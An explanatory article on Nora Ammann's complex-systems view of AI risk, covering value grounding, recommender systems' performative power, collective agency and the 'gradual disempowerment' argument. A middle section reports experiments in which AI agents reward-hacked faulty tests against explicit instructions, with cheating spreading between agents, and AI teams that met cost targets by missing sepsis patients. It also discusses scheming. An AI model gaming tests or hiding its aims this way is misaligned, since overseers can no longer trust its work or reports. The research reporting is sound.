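# Nora Ammann's complex-systems view of AI risk

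## What does Ammann mean by a complex-systems view of AI?

Nora Ammann is an AI safety researcher. Much of her writing treats AI as one component of a larger system that also contains people, firms, markets and states. She argues that AI could lead to catastrophe through interactions among these components, even if no single AI system tries to seize power.

Ammann's main concern is system-level risk, the danger that comes from interactions among many actors. An engineer who examines each actor alone may not find it. Many of the older arguments about catastrophic AI instead rest on an agent-centric threat model, which attributes catastrophe to the goals and abilities of one AI system or a coordinated group. In the usual version, developers train a very capable system, it ends up with goals they did not intend, and it takes control because control helps with almost any goal. The obvious remedy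 in that case is to examine the system and correct or contain it.

Ammann's background is in complex systems studies, philosophy of science and political philosophy, according to an older Foresight Institute profile, *Nora Ammann*. In 2021 she co-founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), now called Principles of Intelligence, which brings scholars from the natural and social sciences into AI safety research. She writes in *All of Nora_Ammann's Comments + Replies* that she led it until June 2024 and remained on its board when she stepped down. A more recent MATS profile, also titled *Nora Ammann*, mentions a past affiliation with the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague. Jan Kulveit coordinates the university's research on systems that combine natural and artificial intelligence, and the Center for Theoretical Study's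 *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists Ammann as a contributor.

Ammann stopped leading PIBBSS to work on Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme builds tools that let AI agents produce software and control systems with mathematical proofs of correctness. In August 2025 the Institute for Progress still listed her as a Technical Specialist in *Nora Ammann*. Some time before May 2026, ARIA announced in *Safeguarded AI* that she was taking over from David Dalrymple as Programme Director. A later version of the programme's page keeps the announcement but leaves her off the team list without explanation.

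### Basic concepts

A town's bread trade, for example, is a complex adaptive system, meaning that it has many interacting parts that adjust to one another. Each baker sets prices and chooses recipes while watching the customers and the other bakers, and the customers change where they shop in response. These interactions produce a going price for a loaf, which no baker or customer picked and nobody could find by searching a single shop. The going price is an example of emergence, a pattern in the whole that arises from interactions among the parts and that no part has alone.

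A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes part of its later input. For example, a busy bakery can afford a better oven, which brings in more customers, and their money pays for a second oven. This loop amplifies a small early lead. Other loops dampen change. When bread gets expensive, for example, a newcomer opens a shop, and the extra loaves push the price back down.

Over the years, bakeries that cannot pay the rent close, and newcomers copy the ones still open. The rent is a selection pressure, a condition that makes some behaviours or organisations survive and spread more than others. If rents rise high enough, only the bakeries that use cheap flour will remain, and the town's bread will change even if no baker changes their mind about cheap flour.

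*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, a peer-reviewed review article, attributes the same properties to AI systems and their surroundings, along with failures that cascade from one part to the next. One of its examples is a feedback loop in which developers train AI models on synthetic data, meaning the output of other models. *Role of the complex adaptive systems approach*, a book chapter about societies and their natural environments, goes further. It treats the outcomes of such systems as impossible to predict and emphasizes processes and historical trajectories instead. Ammann does not need a claim that strong, and it would conflict with her project, because no one could argue that a particular outcome is a danger if complex systems were entirely unpredictable.

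### The bet on "intelligence-in-the-wild"

In 2022 Ammann gave a reason to think that knowledge of bakeries, ant colonies or brains might carry over to AI, which is not obvious. She called this learning from "intelligence-in-the-wild", and described it as a bet because researchers cannot know whether an approach will work before they try it. This uncertainty is also why a young field should place several bets at once, as an investor holds more than one stock.

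The bet assumes that people can learn about intelligent behaviour by studying systems that already show it, such as organisms and societies. It also assumes that intelligent behaviour follows principles that hold, at least in part, across scales and substrates (what systems run on, such as cells, silicon or a company's staff). Without the second assumption, what a biologist learns about ants might not apply to software.

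The phrase "at least in part" matters because Ammann does not assume perfect parallels. She expects to learn as much from where an analogy breaks as from where it holds. She borrows the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution and marginal ones that fit the theory less well. Using this distinction, a researcher can compare a market with a brain without first settling whether a market is "really" intelligent.

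Ammann used learning as her worked example, comparing it across several kinds of system, though she warned that she did not vouch for the details. At a minimum, such a comparison can raise a question, such as whether science as a whole pursues goals. When researchers understand one system better than another, they can also use it to decide what to look for in the other, as with biological and cultural evolution. Engineers can also borrow solutions and, perhaps more usefully, learn from known failures.

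Ammann discussed Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Firms aim at profit, yet markets still provide much of what people value. She asked why, and whether policies against monopoly might suggest ways to make machine-learning systems more robust. She also imagined the link between profit and what people value failing completely, in an economy of two AI-run firms that makes profits but nothing useful to humans.

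Comparisons this loose could support almost any conclusion, so Ammann needs a rule for telling usable analogies from useless ones. She takes it from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon distinguished an artefact's inner system from its outer environment. He observed that very different inner systems can reach the same goal in the same range of environments, which makes them functionally equivalent. For example, one thermostat uses a metal strip that bends as it warms and another uses a chip, but both hold the room at 20 degrees.

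Simon also argued that investigators seldom want to explain everything about a system. Often the behaviour they are studying depends only on how the parts fit together and on a few properties of those parts, so they can ignore the rest. Ammann derives a two-part test from this. The systems must do the same job in relation to their environments, and there must be an abstraction that leaves out the details of construction but keeps what matters for the behaviour being studied. Whether two systems pass therefore depends on which behaviour that is. The two thermostats pass if the question is how warm the room will get, but may well fail if it is what happens in a power cut.

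Simon illustrated the idea with electricity. Current from the nuclear station at Shippingport did not "simulate" current from a coal plant, since Maxwell's equations hold for both. Ammann thinks intelligent behaviour is a robust abstraction of the same kind. This seems the least developed step in the argument. The electrical example is persuasive because engineers can check the equations against either power station. Nobody has comparable equations for brains, markets and neural networks, so the claim that these share principles is a hypothesis that researchers have to test one comparison at a time.

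Ammann herself warned that an attractive analogy can only begin an investigation, and that the intuitions behind it eventually need a basis in "empiricism or formalisation". Her model for this is the laboratory of the biologist Michael Levin. Levin and colleagues define intelligence as a degree of competence at reaching a goal despite changing circumstances and new disturbances, a definition that does not require a brain. The group studies, among other things, how electrical signals among cells help a body grow into the right shape, and has used its ideas in synthetic biology and biomedicine. This work is good evidence that the approach can work for living tissue, but Ammann's account of AI risk also needs it to work for firms and states, which is a larger extrapolation.

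PIBBSS tested the bet in the summer of 2022, when it brought together 20 fellows, from neuroscience, evolutionary biology, philosophy, economics and other fields, and 14 mentors for a twelve-week programme. The fellows worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Afterwards the organisers judged that at least six to ten fellows had made interesting progress, but that too little of it had been put into a form others could read. They also found that ideas meant for present-day machine learning were the hardest to carry over, because fellows needed new concepts and more technical background than the programme gave them. The organisers were assessing their own programme and had no comparison group. Their results suggest that scholars from distant fields will work on alignment, but don't show whether the resulting ideas are correct.

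### The dialogue with Habryka

In December 2023, Ammann debated the value of this research with Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, in *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*. Habryka started with a strong prior that complex-systems thinking is "usually a trap". Habryka had a few times spent a lot of time on work from the field, including work from the Santa Fe Institute, its best-known centre, and concluded that the researchers "weren't really saying anything".

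Habryka's explanation was that a research community advances when its members share a language and a way of settling disputes, as experimenters do with statistics and mathematicians with proof. Each person can then build on others' work in small steps. Habryka argued that a lot of interdisciplinary work starts without any such shared method. Habryka also thought that PIBBSS overvalued intellectual diversity, because general ability accounts for most of the difference in what people contribute to a problem. As evidence, Habryka wrongly said that researchers win Nobel Prizes in two fields "not that rare[ly]"; such double winners are extremely rare. This error does not affect the argument about shared method.

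Ammann was not willing to "die on the hill" of complex systems research as a field, and she agreed that some work under that label is bad or hollow. She thought one of the papers Habryka had linked was a fair example, because it applied a clever method to a more or less random phenomenon with no larger idea behind it.

Ammann maintained that complex systems research has shared methods. The field grew out of physics, network science and the study of dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time. While most disciplines are defined by a subject, such as living things or the economy, complex systems researchers define their field by a set of methods, on the premise that the same methods yield understanding in many domains. If so, the better work in the field can correct its errors in the way Habryka described. Habryka liked this way of defining a field but was still unclear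 about what the methods were.

Readers of the dialogue did not agree on a definition. Some cited David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, who counts a system as complex only if it internally encodes the world it lives in, as a genome or a brain does. He excludes hurricanes, which organise themselves but encode nothing. *On Complexity Science*, a LessWrong post that credits Ammann, reduces the subject to how particles would interact if they could "think". Another reader thought this missed the core of the field, which they saw as applying physicists' methods to things like the internet and transport networks. Habryka's complaint was therefore partly fair, at least as a complaint about how the field presents itself. Krakauer's definition seems more useful for AI risk, since people, firms and AI systems all act on expectations about one another.

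Ammann's argument about environments applies more directly to AI. Researchers can legitimately study what inside a system causes a behaviour by holding the environment fixed and varying the internals. Ammann calls it naive reductionism when they then conclude that the behaviour has only internal causes, forgetting that they fixed the environment themselves. For example, a gardener who sows ten varieties of bean in identical soil will correctly trace the differences in height to the seed, but this doesn't show that soil has no effect on height.

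Applied to AI, the argument is a reason not to read too much into tests of one model in one setting. Such tests can show how behaviour varies with training, but not what the same model would do, or what harm would follow, among competing firms, hurried users and other models. A defender of the agent-centric view could reply that a sufficiently capable system with bad goals might be dangerous in nearly every environment, in which case holding the environment fixed would lose little. Ammann's argument does not refute this. The disagreement depends on how much of the variation in outcomes the environment explains, and experiments that never vary the environment cannot measure that.

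In forum comments, Ammann applies the idea to scheming, where an AI system hides its real aims, and to recommender systems, which select what people see online. On what she calls an "internalist" notion of scheming, the system has one goal but acts as if it had another until a suitable moment. She asked whether an "externalist" notion, which does not define scheming by the system's internals, might sometimes be the right one. On recommender systems, she agreed with a reader's objection that they do not necessarily try to make people more predictable. In her account, the pressure towards predictability comes from the combination of predictions that change the behaviour they predict and the economic setting in which companies use them. Whether the resulting influence on people counts as a side effect or as something the system has an incentive to produce then depends on where one draws the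 boundary around the optimiser, for example around the software alone or around the company that runs it.

These ways of looking at a problem don't explain how a catastrophe would unfold. Ammann acknowledged the gap in a comment under the Habryka dialogue. A reader had asked for systematic comparisons, in which researchers apply several methods to one problem in the same computational environment and see which gives the best answer. Ammann wanted more work of this sort on AI risk. She wrote that people had lately stated the "more classical" arguments more clearly but were "a bit behind" on the case from complex systems, which she also called "multi-multi" (many AI systems that serve many people) and "messy transitions". She didn't define the last phrase there, but it suggests a transition to advanced AI with many actors and no single decisive event. She thought that the Cooperative AI Foundation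 might have something in progress and that the subject needed more work. In January 2025, she and several co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that sets out one such case at greater length.

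## How can harm arise when no single AI is to blame?

In 2022, Ammann imagined an economy of two AI-run firms. One makes mining machines and the other mines iron, and each buys the other's product to make more of its own. Both can grow and make a profit without ever selling anything to a person. Ammann wrote that such an economy faces a "value grounding problem". Value grounding is her term for the link that keeps a process such as a market responsive to what people value. In today's economy, that link exists mostly because firms sell to people, or to other firms that do.

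The example comes from *Ascended Economy?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander in which the goods are steel and mining robots. Alexander gets to this economy in small steps, none of which requires anyone to want an economy without people. He starts with a battery company whose inventor wants to improve the world, whose workers want to support their families and whose batteries end up in a mother's car. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time because this is more profitable. Eventually an automated fund owns the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials.

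In an invented example, households spend 90 a year on the two firms' products and the firms spend 10 on each other's. If household spending stays at 90 while trade between the firms grows by 20% a year, the household share of sales falls from 90% to about 59% after ten years and 19% after twenty. A manager who wants higher sales has less and less reason to think about households, even though the firms never turn one away.

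So far nobody is worse off, since households can still buy what they bought before. Harm arises only under further conditions, such as competition for scarce inputs. Suppose all these purchases draw on one fixed supply of iron, which goes to buyers in proportion to what they spend. The household share of the iron then also falls to 59% and later 19%, while the price of iron rises almost fivefold. Households end up with much less iron, although neither firm set out to take it from them.

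The economist Robert Murphy (2016) answered this in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*, pointing out that robots cannot multiply without human approval if humans own the raw materials. In the illustration, households that own the mines would collect the higher price and could use it to outbid the machines. When a reader asked what would stop very efficient robots from buying up the land, Murphy replied that robots would act for themselves only if an owner chose to release them. This seems right about formal ownership, but if a few people owned all the mines, most households would face the higher price without the extra income. The outcome also depends on whether governments still respond to people, since changes in the economy can feed back into politics and culture.

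Alexander had doubts too. He thought a closed loop could form only by accident, because companies exist to sell things somebody wants, and nobody wants a closed loop. He gave a real example of such an accident, in which two bidding algorithms drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. He also worried about long supply chains, where each firm serves the next one slightly badly and the hundredth firm may be doing something quite useless to people. But he didn't expect the future to look like this, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge from a lab before anyone could build an economy around it. The two-firm economy is therefore best read as showing that firms can profit without meeting human needs, not as evidence of how likely that is.

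### Predictions that change people

Recommender systems are a less speculative case. Ammann discussed them in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a 2023 series of posts about AI systems that alter what people want. She argued that human values are malleable, that AI systems will get better at changing them, and that only some changes in values are problematic. Designers therefore have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

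Ammann judges whether a change in someone's values is legitimate by how it comes about, whatever the person ends up valuing. She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, spends weeks listening, and could stop at any time. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley becomes obsessed after watching many jazz videos that a recommender system keeps showing him. Ammann asks how far each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. By this standard, Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't.

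Finley's case is harder. Ammann first called it ambiguous, because the platform may exploit compulsive habits but does not coerce anyone. In a later post of the series, *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she was firmer and called a change in users' values illegitimate when the platform's power over them drives it. She does not fully reconcile the two judgements. She describes her account of legitimacy as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education, where adults shape a child's values long before the child can direct the process.

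To describe how much power a platform has, Ammann borrows a measure from Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*. A prediction is performative when it changes the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) uses the example of traffic: drivers who see a forecast of a jam may take another road, so whoever publishes the forecast can influence the traffic. Performative power is the largest average change that a firm could cause among the people who use its system:

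P = maximum over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here u is a user, z(u) is the current data about that user, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, such as changing its ranking algorithm. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. Strictly, the maximum is a supremum. For example, a video platform might have only two possible changes to its ranking. If one would shift daily viewing by 4 minutes per user on average and the other by 10, the platform's performative power is 10 minutes.

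Hardt and colleagues use performative power to separate learning from steering. A firm that learns fits its model to data about how people already behave. A firm that steers also anticipates how people will respond to the model, and picks one that moves them towards behaviour it can predict or sell more easily. They prove that a firm's performative power limits how much it can gain from steering, so a firm with very little of it can do no better than learn from existing data.

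In their theoretical model of a market, a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most performative power, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none. This supports Ammann's argument because the same software can have a large or small effect depending on whether users have alternatives, which an engineer would miss by inspecting only the software. Ammann acknowledges that the measure is limited because it records changes in behaviour, and people can watch different videos without their values changing.

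Ammann added that platforms tend to make people more predictable, because predictable behaviour is easier to turn into advertising revenue. An AI assistant scored on how well it guesses what its user wants might do the same, narrowing the user's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries.

In *All of micahcarroll's Comments + Replies*, the reader micahcarroll objected that recommenders need not make anyone more predictable. A system might do better if a person's tastes kept changing within a range where the person would click on almost anything. The reader added that most recommenders looked only one step ahead, at what the user was most likely to click on next, and that clickbait can get that click while making later behaviour harder to predict. Ammann had cited studies in which recommenders made viewing more uniform. The reader regarded this as an accidental side effect, like the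 way television changed how people consume information, and thought most people were worried instead about systems that plan how to change their users.

Ammann conceded the point and attributed the pressure towards predictability to the combination of the predictions and their economic setting. She did not find this very reassuring, because she thought it would be extremely hard to keep AI models out of that setting.

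### Where does the optimiser end?

In the same reply, Ammann said that the distinction between side effects and incentives depends on "where you draw the boundary around the optimizer". An optimiser here is any process that selects among options by some measure, such as clicks or profit. Ammann described three cases.

One case is a short-sighted recommender inside a profit-seeking economy, which Ammann thought was the situation at the time. The software chooses the next video and has no plan for the viewer. But suppose the company tests two versions of the software every week and keeps the one that earns more. After a year, it may have a version that makes its users more uniform, even though no version aimed at that and no employee asked for it. Hardt and colleagues list this kind of testing among the ways a firm can steer its users. The change in users is a side effect if we look only at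 the software, but if we include the company and its weekly tests, the company is selecting for whatever changes in users raise its earnings.

In another case, a single AI system is so powerful that it plans and carries out the influence itself. An agent-centric threat model describes this situation, and Ammann accepts that it could happen.

In the remaining case, the economy as a whole is the optimiser. AI has sped up and connected the economy so much that Ammann thinks it makes sense to treat the influence on people as incentivised, even though many of the causes lie outside any particular AI system. She gives Alexander's ascended economy as an example. An auditor could examine every system in it and find only software that does a narrow job well.

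The reader also made an argument that the three cases don't answer. Even a completely benevolent firm would have trouble, because nobody knows how to specify which changes in a person's values are legitimate. If the firm trains an assistant to pursue a badly specified goal over many steps, the assistant may learn to change the user, since the user is part of the world it acts on. The reader expected most advanced systems to have such long-term goals. If that is right, much of the danger lies within the second boundary, which is drawn around a single AI system, and better training could remove it. Ammann's account adds most in cases where training succeeds but the commercial pressure remains.

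### Groups as agents

Kulveit, Ammann's colleague in Prague, has a way of making sense of treating an economy as an optimiser. When Filan interviewed him in 2024 for *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means describing a system in terms of what it wants and believes. For Kulveit, a system is an agent if such a description is short and works well. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than an account of the cat's muscles. Like Simon's test for analogies, this depends on whether one can leave out most of the detail and still explain the behaviour.

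The same test applies to groups. Collective agency is the degree to which it makes sense to describe a group, such as a firm or a state, as pursuing its own goals. A group can have it without being conscious or having a leader who holds the goal. The company with the weekly tests has some collective agency, because we can predict its next software change better by assuming it is trying to keep people watching than by describing what each programmer does.

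Kulveit is interested in how agency at one level affects agency at another. A well-functioning family can leave each of its members more capable, whereas a cult gains agency at the expense of its members. Kulveit thinks the cult is hard to describe formally because its members approve of what they are doing, so their preferences match the group's. Game theory covers agents on the same level, such as two firms or two countries. Social choice theory covers how members' preferences are combined into a group decision, but it can't easily express the idea that a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Models of markets and traders include influence in both directions, though in Kulveit's view they allow too few kinds of interaction.

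Kulveit connects this to AI with a scenario in which companies and states gradually move more of their thinking from employees to AI systems. The company remains an agent throughout, while the people in it lose power.

Ammann raised the same problem in 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, where she asked what a "vertical game theory" would look like. Her example was cancer, in which individual cells stop responding to the body and start acting against it. Neither she nor Kulveit had such a theory, so collective agency is a useful description, but nobody can currently measure it in an economy.

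Much of that interview was about interacting AI systems. Ammann wanted something like interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model) for groups of agents, and said researchers were extremely far from having it. She considered ecology as a guide, since it studies how species compete for resources. But she found it hard to say what the resources or territory would be when language models exchange text, and methods from animal fieldwork don't carry over easily. Researchers had begun to let models talk to one another, but she hadn't yet seen an experiment that changed her mind much.

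### Experiments on groups of AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a later report that Lewis Hammond, Kulveit and many others wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation, identifies three types of failure in groups of AI agents: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also lists seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency and multi-agent security. The two-firm economy doesn't fit the failure types well, because its firms cooperate openly and successfully. Two of the risk factors, selection pressures and emergent agency, describe it better.

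Two studies from November 2026, neither by Ammann, provide the kind of experiment that was missing in 2023. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program failed. Vaid instructed them not to game the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Agents that wrote code to pass the test anyway were reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a good score.

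Of the agents who worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid found that the difference came from one sentence, given only to the teams, saying that the system would accept any program that passed the tests they could see. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given this sentence, and 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. The first cheats therefore came from the agents' environment, as Ammann might expect, but not from interaction between agents.

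Interaction had a large effect after that. When Vaid added one accepted cheat to the record that teammates shared, cheating rose from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated as well. The record may have encouraged cheating partly by suggesting it was allowed and partly by showing how to pass.

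Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the share of agents who cheated at 12%. The cheating did not continue when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It was more persistent within a single conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had not.

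Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is some evidence for the agent-centric view that the right training can make a model behave well even when other agents don't, although Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did. The experiments also differ from Ammann's examples because an investigator could easily find someone to blame. Every cheating agent broke an explicit rule, and in most experiments Vaid had planted the first cheat.

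The other study comes closer to the two-firm economy, because its agents mostly just did their jobs. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them and nobody else would have cost an average of $1,445.

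The teams sacrificed more patients to save money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. More capable models had larger gaps on this task, but on a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator could not have predicted either result by testing one agent alone.

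Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to one part of the program, and teams less often than the single agent tested the finished program, noticed that it missed patients or tried to fix it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage over the teams fell from 24 points to 4. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the gap itself, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random and the AI model that labelled them from transcripts had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

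Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's work. The study covers only Claude models, so other models might respond differently.

Both studies show that interaction can change how AI agents behave, which tests of one agent at a time would miss, but neither shows well-behaved agents moving a whole society away from what people value. The experiments lasted a few rounds or one small project and included no people whose incomes or tastes could change. The remedy for the teams also relied on an outside operator who could reorganise them, and an economy of competing firms has no such operator.

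## Why might people lose influence without an AI takeover?

People could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces human participation. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud call this gradual disempowerment in their January 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. A peer-reviewed version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at a machine-learning conference later that year.

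Their argument comes down to six premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. AI will become a more competitive substitute for people in almost every role.
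4. Firms, governments and individuals that keep people in those roles will lose ground to those that don't.
5. As human participation shrinks, both kinds of influence in premise 2 weaken. AI systems then pursue whatever the remaining incentives reward, including things that are bad for people.
6. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can speed up losses in the others.
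7. People could therefore permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps the means to stay alive.

Premise 2 is the most original. It extends Ammann's idea of value grounding from markets to culture and government. Unlike voting, the influence people have because others need them is hard to notice or test because, as Kulveit and colleagues write, "we have never seen its absence". Premises 3 and 4 are forecasts, and a reader who rejects either one can accept the rest without worrying much.

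Some critics doubt premise 1. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum essay, questions whether institutions serve people well enough today for anyone to notice and correct a decline. The economist Tyler Cowen asked in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) when humans were ever in control. Duvenaud partly agrees with them. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in January 2026 that people's control over states is already weak, and that Western governments have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. If he is right, the argument doesn't require much democratic control today, but it depends even more on premise 2.

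### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. People therefore drive most demand and supply. They earn money by being useful and spend it on what they want. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, who then have less influence as customers.

Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that could reduce people's influence. A firm whose managers review every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while an accountant needs years of training. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff that mostly don't apply to software. And if students avoid translation just because they expect AI to take it over, fewer good translators will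 compete with the software.

The paper describes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or other necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them, much as in the two-firm economy. The paper also includes a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a period of good wages would not refute its argument.

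Labour data can test only the first step, whether AI is replacing workers, and don't measure political influence. So far the evidence is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of less exposed peers, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. An earlier version reported a 16% decline, and Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that AI was not the most plausible explanation for it. In France, DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that it is too early to determine the total effect, while firms surveyed by Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France expect a moderately negative effect over three years.

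The paper's argument about culture draws on evolutionary theory. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Kulveit had pushed for this part of the paper and developed it. Ideas and habits compete to spread, and some help the people who adopt them while others spread at their expense. Until now, even the harmful ones have needed living people to pass them on. Communities with ruinous beliefs tended to lose out to their neighbours, and the beliefs died out with them. This selection pressure disappears if AI systems can create, choose and pass on ideas themselves.

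The authors' early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, fell into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm and people did much of the spreading, so the example suggests only that some ideas may persist because AI models reproduce them easily.

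States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can use their discretion. If a government gets most of its revenue from AI companies, and AI also does the policing and drafts the laws, it loses little by ignoring the public. Elections could still continue. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, answers such worries by saying that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would accept that people might keep the vote, but doubt it would still change what the government does.

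The best existing evidence for this part comes from rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and depend less on taxpayers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares these states to ones that would live off taxes on AI, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. They are better examples of relative disempowerment, because their citizens can live comfortably with little say over the government.

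### A loop across all three

Suppose a delivery company replaces most of its drivers with AI and its profits rise. It spends some of the money on lobbying against a bill that would require human supervisors, and some on advertisements that present automated delivery as safer. The tobacco industry, which Kulveit and colleagues give as a precedent, influenced policy and public attitudes in this way for decades. Legislators now hear less from the drivers' union, which has lost its members, and more from the company, which pays a growing share of taxes. They drop the bill. The company then replaces its supervisors too, which leaves it more money for the next campaign.

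Nobody in this example wants people in general to lose influence. The company wants profits, the legislators want revenue and voters want cheap deliveries.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can shift the problem from one to the other. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but people then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. Giving the state power to protect culture from AI creates a similar problem, since officials then decide what people may say and see.

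An amplifying loop can level off, however. If 10 lost jobs lead to 5 more through lobbying, and those to 2.5 more, the total never exceeds 20. Replacement keeps accelerating only if each round of job losses is larger than the one before. Kulveit and colleagues give historical examples of the separate links but don't estimate how strong they are, so they have shown that such a loop is possible but not how far it would go.

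### Comparison with agent-centric threat models

| | Agent-centric threat model | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An AI system or coordinated group has goals its developers did not intend | Competition rewards those who replace people, and institutions stop needing them |
| Speed | Usually sudden, once the AI can win | Step by step, with no jump in AI abilities required |
| Hostile intent | The AI seeks control, at least as a means to its goals | Nobody needs to seek control over humanity |
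| Warning signs | Deception or power-seeking by a particular system | A falling human share of income, decisions and cultural influence |
| Remedy | Align, test and contain the AI | Also keep the economy, culture and the state responsive to people |

A gradual loss of control could still end suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents, and non-linear, so small changes can build up until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is that people lose influence gradually, perhaps until AI runs much of the military, and then lose control quickly through a coup or some other event. In that case, the gradual process would help bring about the sudden one, and both threat models would be partly right.

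A gradual loss of influence could be hard to notice because relative disempowerment could look like prosperity. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that people might not detect subtle decreases in control until they have ceded authority. Loss of influence over culture is even harder to notice. According to *Memetic Capture* (2026), people judge cultural change by preferences that culture itself has formed, so they may never feel that they have lost anything. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but produce work that fits human values less well, people could lose influence while keeping their jobs.

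*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence on AI is not necessarily disempowerment, and that the existential concern arises when people permanently lose realistic means of changing the arrangement. This is a more useful test than counting the tasks AI performs. A hospital that uses AI for every diagnosis but could retrain its doctors within a year would pass, while one that depends on AI to check whether the AI is working might not.

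### Would faithful AI systems prevent it?

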